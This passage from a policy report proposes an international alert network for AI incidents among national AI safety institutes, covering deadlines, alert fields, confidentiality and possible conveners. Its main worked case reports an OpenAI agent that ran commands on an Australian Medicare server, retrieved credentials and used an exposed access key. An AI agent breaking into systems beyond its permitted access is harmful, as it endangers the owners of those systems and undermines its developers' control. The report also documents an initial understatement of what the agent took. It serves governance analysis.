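International rules are less strict. The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations created a committee of all the member countries to help implement them, but it must work in a "non-punitive" manner. Under the nuclear convention, states first negotiate over a dispute. If they cannot settle it within a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them has opted out. A ruling that comes years later cannot help a country that needed an immediate warning. An AI network could put some pressure on slow members without a court by requiring them to explain late reports,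 as DORA does, and publishing how long each member took at each interval.

### Whether states keep to such deadlines

States seem to manage contact points better than any other part of the process. In 2017, WHO had round-the-clock contact details for 98% of national focal points, according to its *National IHR Focal Points*. But the staff with primary responsibility turned over at about 20% a year. At that rate, the Network's ten members would have about two new lead officers every year, so they would need regular drills. A full contact list is also weak evidence that anybody sends notices on time.

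The notorious failures happened when a government was slow to tell others what it knew. The Chernobyl reactor exploded early on April 26, 1986, and the Soviet government did not announce it until the evening of April 28, after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Early Notification Convention that September. It came into force a month later, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

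Radioactive releases can still go unreported under the convention. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive isotope. Scientists later traced the probable source to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there. The amounts that reached other countries were very small, so it is debatable whether the convention required a notice.

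In a better-known example, under the International Health Regulations, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on December 31, 2019, from a public statement by the city's health authority. It asked China for information on January 1 and received it on January 3, although the Regulations allow 24 hours. These few famous examples show that a legal deadline alone will not make a reluctant government share information, but they don't show how often governments comply, because punctual notices rarely become famous.

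Food safety offers some evidence that alerts help when states do send them. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) counts 10,490 notifications in 2025, or about 29 a day, across RASFF and related networks on matters such as animal welfare. Food and feed alerts rose by 14%. In one case the report describes, infant formula was contaminated with cereulide, a toxin, and companies and authorities traced it to a common supplier as notifications from different countries accumulated.

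The Commission runs the system it is praising, and nobody knows how long the search would have taken without it. Its account still plausibly explains why early, incomplete alerts are worth sending, since no single country's notice would have identified the supplier. The same report describes a *Salmonella* outbreak that investigators linked to small tomatoes from Sicily. It began in 2023 and had caused more than 400 reported cases by the end of 2025. Quick messages between governments did not remove the bacteria from the growers' surroundings, and they would not by themselves fix a fault in an AI model.

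### What carries over to AI

Most features of a food-safety alert system carry over easily to AI incidents, including round-the-clock contacts, short first warnings, a label for unverified reports, queries answered within 24 hours and a procedure for withdrawals.

AI institutes lack the surveillance that supports incident reporting in other fields. Health ministries hear from clinics and laboratories, food inspectors take samples at the border, and nuclear regulators have radiation monitors. Neighbouring countries have monitors too, which is how Sweden learned of Chernobyl before Moscow said anything. The health rules can give a state 48 hours to assess an event because the state has its own means of doing so. An AI institute assessing the Medicare breach would have needed OpenAI's logs, and would have spent most of its 48 hours waiting for the company to reply.

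The company often has incomplete information too, since it cannot see what a thief does with a stolen model. Another government may see the harm without knowing that AI was involved. Gomez and colleagues treat this split in information as one of three conditions that together justify escalating before anyone has confirmed harm. The others are that there is little time to intervene and that severe, irreversible harm is likely without intervention. In such cases, starting the relay clock only after a complete national assessment would be a serious mistake, because no single country could complete one.

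NIS2 and DORA are therefore better models for the early intervals than the health or nuclear rules. In cybersecurity and finance, as in AI, companies hold the evidence, and the law requires them to report within hours. If companies had to warn their institute within 24 hours, as under NIS2, and the institute had to relay the warning within 48 hours of receiving it, other institutes would hear within three days of the company becoming aware of an incident, instead of 17 days. The institute would have to validate the warning within those 48 hours. It would also need the power to question the company and require answers by a short deadline, since a first warning will rarely contain enough for an assessment.

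AI incidents also differ in who should receive the alert. After a nuclear accident, a state can use the weather forecast to work out which neighbours are at risk, and a food authority can follow delivery records. When an AI agent breaks into a server, the victim is identifiable, so the alert should go first to the victim's state, ideally by telephone. A faulty update to a popular chatbot affects almost everyone at once, so alerting all members would be quicker than spending a day deciding which to tell.

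Hodes expects the notification agreements to be working within months. Members could probably exchange telephone numbers and agree on a 24-hour warning in that time. Building the ability to detect and assess incidents takes much longer. The health rules give states five years to develop those capacities, with a possible two-year extension and, in exceptional circumstances, another two years.

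## What an alert would contain and what could not be shared

Hodes proposes that institutes exchange "incident data" within 48 hours but does not define the term. It could mean a one-page warning or gigabytes of company logs that no institute could lawfully send abroad.

### What a receiving institute needs first

An institute that receives an alert has to work out whether the same thing is happening in its own country and whether anyone there can stop it. It needs to know which AI system was involved and which version, since one version may have a fault that the next lacks. It also needs to know what the system did, when and where, whether the harm is continuing, what stops it, and whom to call with questions, even at night. The sender should also state what it wants the recipient to do, or that it isn't requesting any action.

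Most other material can wait, including full logs, users' prompts and the root cause. These help investigators explain an incident, but few officials could use them within two days. The exception is a short list of traces, such as the internet addresses an agent used, because other governments can search their own records for them.

OpenAI now accepts the argument for early, incomplete notices. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government within days. Neither statement is binding, but both weaken the argument that a government must wait for a finished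 investigation.

### The OECD's reporting framework

The closest thing to a ready-made form comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria, in effect its fields. They started with 88 criteria from four existing systems, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD portal for product recalls. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the systems and added 19 that covered something the ten missed.

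Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory. The table groups the most relevant fields, with a rough judgement of which an institute could complete within two days.

| Fields | Mandatory? | Possible within 48 hours? |
|---|---|---|
| Title, description, details of the sender | Yes | Yes |
| AI system's link to the incident, severity, type of harm | Yes | Provisionally |
| Supporting material | Yes | Often, but it may be illegal or unsafe to send |
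| Date, country, developer | No | Usually |
| System name and version | No | Yes for a public product; otherwise only if the developer cooperates |
| Action taken | No | First steps only |
| Number of people affected, financial losses | No | Rarely |
| Role of the training data or the model, steps to reproduce the incident | No | Rarely |

A report can therefore be complete without naming the AI system or the country where the incident happened. That is reasonable for a form meant mainly to help policymakers learn from incidents and open to anyone, including victims who may not know which system harmed them, but it would be a poor rule for messages between institutes. Perset and colleagues allow others to make more fields mandatory, and an alert network should require the system, developer, country and action taken, while accepting "unknown" as an answer.

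The network would also have to add fields for whether the incident is continuing and who may see the report, which the framework lacks. It would need to choose one severity scale, because officials who mixed scales would soon misread each other. The OECD's scale runs from "hazard" to "disaster" and puts near misses at the bottom, whereas Gomez and colleagues rate the harm itself from 1 to 5.

### A sample alert for the Medicare breach

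The sample below shows how Australia could have reported the OpenAI agent's break-in. The middle column is a first alert as it could have been sent by early September 12, 48 hours after OpenAI's email arrived. The right-hand column adds what emerged later. The wording of the email comes from Information Age, and most of the later facts come from OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports at length. Only the request and the contact are invented, though the sample assumes Australia already knew the date of the break-in.

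| Item | First alert | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A notice from OpenAI, which Australia has not yet checked | Services Australia confirmed the weakness on September 15 |
| AI system | An OpenAI model, version unknown | An experimental, internal-only model |
| What it did | Ran commands on a government web server without an account, read parts of program files and settings, and wrote a test file. Method to follow once the server is safe | It also retrieved credentials and aggregate statistics |
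| Where and when | A government statistics website in Australia, June 19 | The Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI's models also used the sites of three other Australian bodies |
| Harm | OpenAI reports no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials | Services Australia rated the impact "low". OpenAI's later account contradicts its assurance about credentials |
| Continuing? | OpenAI reports no evidence of ongoing access. The website is still online | The website went offline at 6 pm on September 15 |
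| What stops it | Unknown | OpenAI has blocked live internet access in its research environments |
| Request | Check government statistics websites for similar activity in June | None |
| Contact | Duty officer at Australia's point of contact | Same |

The most important update concerns credentials. In its September 10 email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, and a briefing for the Australian minister repeated this on September 18. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI has not said what the credentials gave access to, so the mistake may have done no damage. But people who are told that no passwords or access keys were taken may not change them, as they would at once if they knew an intruder had them. An alert should therefore include the source of each reassurance and whether anyone has checked it.

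The account of the other three websites also needed an update. Deputy Prime Minister Marles had called the agents' contact with them "entirely normal". OpenAI later said that its agents had found an exposed access key belonging to the Victorian health department's reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and survey statistics. OpenAI added that it was unclear how much of this was meant to be accessible.

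### What Thurnherr would share and withhold

The British and American institutes have the most to share because they have had the closest access to leading AI companies. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes a test for deciding what they should give the Network. Under this test, the institutes should share information that would build trust, agreement or technical capacity, unless it could contain a company's proprietary information or, if leaked, could help someone build more capable AI or endanger national security. If it is unclear whether either exception applies, the information needs a separate decision.

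Applied to particular kinds of information, the test gives these results:

- Share by default: definitions of an AI incident, standards for testing and risk management, testing software, and lessons about running an institute.
- Decide case by case: early research results, detailed testing methods, forecasts of what future models will do, and test results for models that are already public.
- Withhold from the Network, but perhaps share with a trusted ally: detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, test results for unreleased models, access to those models, and model weights or other company secrets.

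Thurnherr gives two main reasons for caution. Companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their secrets if it has no power to compel them. A leak could also help a rival state or a criminal, and detailed incident reports are especially risky because they may show a thief where a company's defences are weak.

This conflicts with Hodes's plan for all members to exchange incident data, but only partly. Thurnherr would allow less detailed reports of cyber incidents, and a short alert could be one. Thurnherr's categories also do not cover a company's model attacking somebody else. In the Medicare case, the weakness was in Australia's own server, so Australia had the strongest claim to the details and the best reason to decide who else saw them.

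Thurnherr expects the proposal to need frequent revision, partly because the institutes may gain powers to compel companies. In the United States, President Trump's AI task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. If that becomes an enforceable duty, losing a company's goodwill will matter less, but leaks will be just as dangerous.

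### Legal and practical barriers

A first alert can mostly avoid trade secrets, because a foreign institute needs to know that a model is faulty but seldom needs to know how the company trained it. Unreleased models are harder, since their existence may itself be a secret. In that case, the alert could name the developer and refer only to "an internal model". An institute that tests models under a voluntary agreement will usually have promised confidentiality. The agreement should therefore include an exception for alerts from the start, because lawyers would not have time to negotiate one within 48 hours of an incident.

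Companies may also doubt that governments can keep secrets, even when they promise to. Australia's internal messages about the Medicare breach became public because a senator asked for them, and an alert from a foreign institute could have been released with them.

Governments restrict their own information too. The Australian briefing described the Medicare breach as both "classified" and "low impact", so even low-impact incidents can be classified. Intelligence agencies often share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on without permission. Four of the Network's ten members (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia) belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and would find it easier to exchange such material with each other than with Kenya or South Korea. The usual solution is a second version without the secret parts, which someone with the right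 clearance has to write and approve.

Personal data is hardest to handle when the evidence consists of conversations. A chatbot user's messages may reveal an illness or a suicide attempt, and removing the user's name does not always hide who wrote them. EU law restricts the transfer of personal data to other countries, which would affect France's institute and the EU's AI Office. A first alert can usually omit such data. The Medicare alert needed none, and an alert about a chatbot that encourages self-harm could describe the pattern without quoting anyone.

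Illegal images are harder to handle, as the Grok case would have shown. In many countries it is a crime to possess or send sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, and good intentions may not be a defence. Yet supporting material is one of the OECD's seven mandatory fields. An institute could fill this field with a written description, a count of the images and the reference number of a police file. Police and online platforms also exchange digital fingerprints of known abuse images, which let them recognise a copy without holding the original. But these fingerprints would not help identify new images from the same tool, because each one is different.

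An alert can also help attackers if it explains how to exploit a weakness that has not been fixed. When the 48 hours ended on September 12, the Medicare portal was still online, and anyone who knew the method could have broken in. Sending the "steps to reproduce", one of the OECD's optional fields, would have given nine other governments, and anyone spying on them, a way into an Australian health agency's server. Withholding the method for three more days would have done recipients little harm. The right delay is much harder to judge when the weakness is in an AI model, because the developer may have no reliable way to fix it. A rule that kept all details secret until a fix was ready could keep them secret indefinitely.

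A government may need technical information from a company that it might also prosecute. Prime Minister Albanese said the Australian investigation would consider whether to refer the breach to the police, ITPro reported. OpenAI was giving the same government technical information that could become evidence against the company. A government cannot solve this conflict by promising never to prosecute. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, said that policymakers should first consider enforcing the laws that already forbid computer intrusions, according to Cyprus Mail.

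A workable compromise would let recipients use an alert to protect people and systems, but require prosecutors to request evidence through the usual legal channels. Those channels are slower, often by months, but prosecutors would probably have to use them anyway, since a hurried summary from a foreign institute is weak evidence. Members would still have to tell companies that a court might order disclosure.

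### How the United States cut off Britain

Even close allies can lose access to information about AI at short notice. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners. Britain's AI Security Institute missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model for the first time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

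On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the British institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model" and said the US wanted to secure its own systems first. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

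Britain kept some access, since its institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The restriction was also fairly short. On October 11, 17 days after Politico's report and 40 days after the release of Mythos 5.1, The Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its decision. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models.

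American developers may again give Britain early access, but under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The one new model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, comes from Google, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that when asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

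The restriction may have affected every member of the Network outside the United States, not only Britain. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that the Trump administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States.

The dispute was about access to models, so it does not prove that Washington would hold back an incident alert, but the official's reason would apply at least as well to a newly discovered weakness. If American agencies spent weeks securing their own systems before telling anyone, alerts about the most dangerous incidents would miss a 48-hour deadline. Washington and London also trust each other far more than either trusts Beijing. The network's rules should let a member delay technical details for security reasons, but still require it to report on time that an incident has happened, which system was involved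 and whom to call.

### What the remedies cost

Cybersecurity teams already label messages by who may read them. Under their Traffic Light Protocol, "red" information is for the named recipients only, "amber" may go to people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it, "green" may go to the wider professional community, and "clear" may go to anyone. Adding a label takes seconds, but a restrictive label can delay a fix, because an AI safety institute can rarely fix anything itself. If Australia's institute had received a red alert about the Medicare portal, it would have had to ask permission before telling Services Australia, which ran the portal. Every alert, whatever its label, should therefore allow the recipient to tell the owners of affected systems.

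Limits on use control what recipients do with information once they have it. The Frontier Model Forum lets its member companies use shared information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as fixing weaknesses in their own systems or planning for incidents. Institutes could adopt a similar list that excludes commercial use and trade policy. Once members had agreed on the list, applying it would take almost no time, but the sender can seldom tell whether a foreign ministry has kept to it. A narrow list might also stop a regulator from acting on harm it learned about from an alert.

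Officials can write a short alert from scratch faster than they can redact a long company report, because redaction requires someone to check every line. The alert can leave out details recipients do not need, such as a victim's name. But if it omits the developer or the model, recipients cannot tell whether their own hospitals or ministries use the affected system.

Some techniques let governments compare information without handing it over. Suppose two institutes each hold a list of internet addresses from suspicious visits and want to know whether the same agent visited both countries. If they exchanged digital fingerprints of the addresses, each could recover the other's addresses. The older and still common kind of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can calculate the fingerprint of every one and look up the matches.

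A method called private set intersection avoids this. Each institute scrambles its own list with a secret key, the two swap lists, and each scrambles the other's list with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so an address on both lists looks the same on each, while the rest stay unreadable.

Institutes would have to install and test such software long before an incident, and it finds only exact matches. OpenAI's agents used third-party browsing services to collect data from one of the Australian sites, so the addresses in that site's records might have belonged to those services rather than to OpenAI.

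A simpler method is to send a question instead of data. The Australian institute could have described the agent's behaviour and asked others to search their own logs and answer yes or no. No personal data would have crossed a border, and most institutes could do this now. But the recipients would have learned something about the attack method, and by September 12 the break-in was 85 days old, so some website owners might already have deleted their logs.

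Secrecy also prevents people outside the network from learning from incidents. In October 2026 about 400 scientists called for an international registry of serious security incidents that would eventually become public, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). An alert network could give each confidential alert an expiry date, perhaps a year after it was sent, and require the sender to justify any extension. Companies might write more guarded reports if they knew the public would one day read them, which is a good reason to publish a summary and keep the original confidential.

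## Who would convene and run the network

Someone would have to store the confidential alerts, keep the list of contacts current and phone any member that had not replied. Hodes gives this work to the Network, the institutes' existing joint body, without discussing whether the Network could do it.

A convener would need:

- authority to call members together at short notice, and a duty on them to answer
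- a secretariat, meaning permanent staff who look after the rules, the forms and the record of who sent what
- a secure channel, with a fallback in case it fails
- a point of contact in every member state, staffed at all hours
- regular drills, because officials change jobs and telephone numbers go out of date
- money that does not depend on a single member's annual budget

### What the Network does now

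As far as its published work shows, the Network has none of these for incidents. When leaders agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to develop a network of institutes, they listed "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents" among the steps they might take, in a statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2024). Six months later, the founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes left such monitoring out of their mission statement. They described the Network as a "forum" and qualified each of its four priorities with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so no member has to share anything.

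The Network has not moved towards incident response since then. In July 2026 its members met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute reports that they showed each other evaluation tools, discussed the difficulties of testing AI agents and marked the completion of their first best-practice document. They plan more such guidance, particularly on agents.

That document, *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated evaluations, in which software grades a model's answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the tests most relevant to Grok and to OpenAI's agents. The omission is reasonable in a first document for outside evaluators, and the text refers readers to other guidance on agents. Still,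 publishing guidance on evaluations is far from running a duty desk.

A companion article by Canada's institute is slightly more relevant. It argues that evaluators should share as much as possible while withholding details that could help an attacker. Officials writing an incident alert would have to make the same choice within hours.

The UK Government says Britain's role as coordinator is to help shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. That role does not give it authority to convene the other nine members in an emergency. The Network's new name accurately describes its members' priorities, though it doesn't rule out an incident function. To add one, the members would have to agree on a new mandate, which the United States might see as a burden on its companies. NIST (2026), the parent agency of the American institute, said its institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests"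 in the Network's discussions, as every government does.

### What a duty desk would cost

A round-the-clock desk needs five people. If each costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the desk would cost about $1 million a year. That is just over 1% of the British institute's reported budget of almost $90 million and about 7% of the $15 million that Lee and Hedlin give for CAISSI, or 10% if the Associated Press's lower figure is right.

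Canada's institute received C$50 million in the country's recent AI strategy, according to Narcity's *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world*. If the money has to last five years, a desk would take more than a tenth of it.

Britain's institute could staff a round-the-clock desk fairly easily. The American centre could probably find the money too, but without a permanent director it may have nobody with the authority to approve an alert overnight. Canada's institute, and any smaller one, would do noticeably less testing if five of its staff worked night shifts.

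A shared desk would need six people instead of the 50 required for ten separate desks. The Network's members fall roughly into three groups of time zones: Asia and the Pacific, Europe and Africa, and North America. Each group would cover eight hours a day, or 56 hours a week, which takes two people.

Each member would still need an official in its own country who could be reached by phone, as in the food system, because staff in Singapore cannot take a website in Nairobi offline. Trust would be a harder problem. A night-time alert about a French hospital might reach a foreign government before it reached the French one. Most members could probably accept that for a short first warning, but not for classified material.

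A secretariat of ten people would cost about another $2 million at the same rate, or $200,000 per member if the ten members paid equally. These sums are small for governments. The Network mainly lacks authority, which its members could grant without spending much.

### Other possible conveners

Several existing organisations have some of what the Network lacks. The table compares them and the new international body that about 400 scientists called for in October 2026 to set containment standards and collect incident reports.

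| Convener | Authority to call members | Secretariat | Secure channel and contacts at all hours | Drills | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | None for incidents | A British coordinator | None announced | Joint testing only | No common fund announced |
| OECD | Can call governments to meetings | Large and permanent | None for AI alerts | None for AI alerts | Members' contributions |
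| G7 | Strong, but over few countries | None; the presidency changes yearly | A contact network for computer crime | None for AI alerts | Each presidency pays |
| United Nations | Widest membership | Large and permanent | A directory of cybersecurity contacts | Checks that the contacts reply | Under strain |
| Cyber response teams and FIRST | Mostly voluntary | Yes, but small | Yes, in many countries | Yes | National budgets and membership fees |
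| The scientists' new body | Whatever its founders agree | To be created | To be created | To be created | To be found |

The OECD would suit the slower jobs, such as maintaining the reporting form and publishing summaries of old alerts. It already has a definition of an AI incident, a reporting form with 29 fields and permanent staff to maintain both. But its committees usually work over months, and it has no office that takes urgent calls about AI. Singapore and Kenya also belong to the Network but not to the OECD.

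The G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, set up a round-the-clock contact network for computer crime cases in the late 1990s, when Russia was joining and the group became the G8. The Budapest Convention later built on that model. The G7 can act fast when its leaders agree, but they don't always agree about AI.

G7 leaders met AI company heads in Evian, France, in June 2026, shortly after Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with a US government directive. SecurityWeek reported that the White House's dispute with the company had added to distrust in Europe of American dominance in AI. A G7 network would also leave out four members of the current network: Australia, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea.

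Only the United Nations can call on almost every state. It has kept a directory of national contacts for cybersecurity since 2024, so it can do at least the simplest part of this work. Its members now want it to take on a much larger role in AI.

In September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, South Africa and Turkey, proposed exploring an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The same day, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

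On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Even if countries met that deadline, they would not have a framework until late 2027, and would then have to implement it. The framework might include an alert system, but it would be a mistake to delay alerts until countries agree on verification and oversight, which are far more contentious than a shared contact list.

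A new body like the one the scientists proposed would have the clearest mandate, since its founders could write incident reporting into its rules from the start. It could also set standards for containing AI systems and use incident reports to find out which standards had failed. But governments would first have to create it, which would probably take years.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has suggested a "technology stability" board. The name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. The G20 created that board in 2009 by enlarging an existing forum, so it could start work quickly. Governments could enlarge the Network in the same way.

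### The cybersecurity teams

Cybersecurity agencies already have most of what a convener needs. Many countries have a national response team that takes reports of attacks at any hour. Under NIS2, the EU's teams form a network, and the EU's cybersecurity agency provides the network's secretariat. Hundreds of teams around the world also belong to FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which maintains the Traffic Light Protocol.

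FIRST can introduce teams to each other and train them, but as an association it cannot order a member to send an alert. Politics also affects it, as when it suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

News of the Medicare breach travelled through this system. The Australian Signals Directorate learned of the breach four days before the country's AI Safety Institute did, and it could have warned foreign agencies through its existing contacts. The system would have been a poor fit for the Grok incident because nobody had broken into anything. Response teams also have little expertise in chatbots that encourage self-harm or AI models that give useful advice on making a pathogen.

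### The Paris Call

In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, governments and AI companies made a loose promise to warn each other. The call came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted in Paris, partly by video, on November 9, 2026. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is the same text.

According to the version of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) published by the Élysée, the French president's office, the discussions showed agreement on the need for a clear and predictable regulatory framework, rigorous evaluation standards, and "tangible and immediate results" in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification. The signatories then made three commitments.

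Under the first, policymakers, researchers and developers will create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks. It will focus particularly on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers. The signatories will publish non-sensitive results in a shared public repository, using a standard format.

Another commitment divides responsibility between developers and policymakers. Developers promise to disclose their models' known capabilities, limits and risks, let qualified independent experts test the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Policymakers promise to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

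The remaining commitment calls for "early warning systems" to flag "serious cyber and AI control incidents", as quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. The signatories will also study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

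The Medicare breach would probably count as a serious cyber incident, although Services Australia's "low" rating makes this debatable. Grok's images fit neither category in the quoted phrase. ABC Color's account is a little broader. It presents cyber incidents and loss of control as examples of serious incidents, so a government could argue for including a case like Grok's.

The Paris Call mentions the Network, but according to ABC Color, the signatories intend to build on its work for the evaluation framework, while the possible new mechanism falls under the commitment on warnings. The evaluation role matches what the Network does. Placing the mechanism under a different commitment suggests that the governments in Paris did not see the Network as the obvious body to handle alerts, although they didn't rule it out.

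News reports disagree about who signed. A statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026), gives this list:

- six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway
- ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia
- four civil society groups: LawZero, SaferAI, the French research institute Ifri, and AI Safety Connect, which Hodes founded

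Global News also names Japan as an endorser. If this is a mistake, it probably arose because Japan's prime minister took part in the meeting. Other reports mention seven companies, but that is the number that sent executives to the meeting, not the number that signed.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The company behind Grok is not on the list of signatories either. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada and France signed. Britain, the Network's coordinator, took part without signing. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the AI Security Institute's expertise and wants AI to be prominent when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

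If the signatories built the dedicated mechanism alone, it would leave out most of the Network, including Australia, which had the most recent reason to want one. New signatories can still join.

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Libnanews noted that the text is not binding and that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* also raised the problem of enforcement and questioned how effective the commitments could be if the two countries leading the AI race did not take part.

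The criticism is fair, and the missing deadline especially weakens the promise of early warning. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after recording it, and without a deadline it could have called even that early. But the Paris Call has one advantage over Hodes's plan, which places no duty on companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have now signed its promise of early warning, so governments could ask them to add a deadline in hours.

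### Whether institutes should run the alerts

The best argument for the institutes is that they can judge what an alert means. A response team can confirm that an agent ran commands on a server, but an institute may be able to work out whether the behaviour came from one faulty version or is likely to appear in other companies' models. It can also test whether a promised fix works.

The institutes have also worked together before. The Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Britain, Singapore and Japan, in which several institutes tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. Staff who have run tests together can call each other when something goes wrong. As Hodes argues, using the existing institutes should also be faster than founding a new organisation.

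Before the Network's first meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed three tests for choosing its work. A topic should be urgent and important for AI safety, suit the institutes' skills, and benefit from collaboration. Incident alerts are clearly urgent and would benefit from collaboration, but they only partly suit the institutes' skills, because the institutes are well suited to assessing a model's behaviour but not to answering calls at night.

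The institutes' lack of legal powers limits their ability to act on alerts more than their ability to send them, because an institute that cannot question a company can still pass on what it has been told.

Political dependence could do more harm, because an institute answers to its government, which can rename it, cut its budget or tell it to keep quiet. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from Britain's institute, which shows how quickly cooperation can stop. A cybersecurity agency also answers to a government, so moving the desk to one would not remove the problem. Rules agreed in advance would help more, particularly one that lets the duty officer send a basic warning without asking a minister.

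Running the alerts could also damage the institutes' relations with companies, as Thurnherr warns that sharing company secrets could. If developers then gave the institutes less access for testing, the institutes would find fewer dangers before release. That loss could outweigh the benefit of faster alerts, because a danger found in testing may never become an incident.

Dividing the work would avoid much of this conflict. The national cybersecurity agency could run the desk and send the first warning, since it already has night staff and a secure channel. It would call in the AI safety institute to assess the system involved, under a rule that keeps incident reports separate from what the institute learned in voluntary testing. An exception to that rule for immediate danger to life would be hard to refuse. The Network could choose the reporting form and severity scale and run joint drills,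 a fairly modest extension of its present work.

Companies may hesitate to report their mistakes under this arrangement, because the Australian Signals Directorate is an intelligence agency and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of another, GCHQ. Officials who routinely handle secrets also tend to classify too much. The desk would also need a list of out-of-hours contacts for incidents that are not cyberattacks. For sexual images of children, these would be the police and the online safety regulator. For a chatbot that encourages suicide, the contact would probably be a health ministry unfamiliar with the Network.

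## Binding states whose laws differ

Even a well-staffed alert desk achieves little if the government receiving the alert has no duty to respond. Hodes wants "binding commitments" and a legal duty to respond within each state's "domestic capabilities". Binding commitments could take several legal forms, and limiting the duty to what a state is capable of could reduce it to almost nothing.

### Treaty, executive agreement, memorandum or law

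| Form | Who can conclude it | Usual time | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments, often with parliament's approval; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present | Often years | Other parties can protest, suspend their own duties, or go to any court the treaty provides for |
| US executive agreement | The president, relying on an earlier treaty, a statute or the president's own powers | Months, or longer if Congress must vote | Same as for a treaty |
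| Memorandum between agencies | The heads of the agencies | Weeks to months | Usually no legal consequence, only a loss of trust |
| Domestic duty to notify | Each legislature, for its own officials | Often a year or more | Domestic courts or auditors may step in; other states usually cannot |

The first two forms differ mainly inside the United States. Under international law, an agreement that states intend to be legally binding is a treaty, whatever they call it. Hodes's notification agreements would need no new treaty body, but if they created legal duties, each government would still have to complete its own approval procedure.

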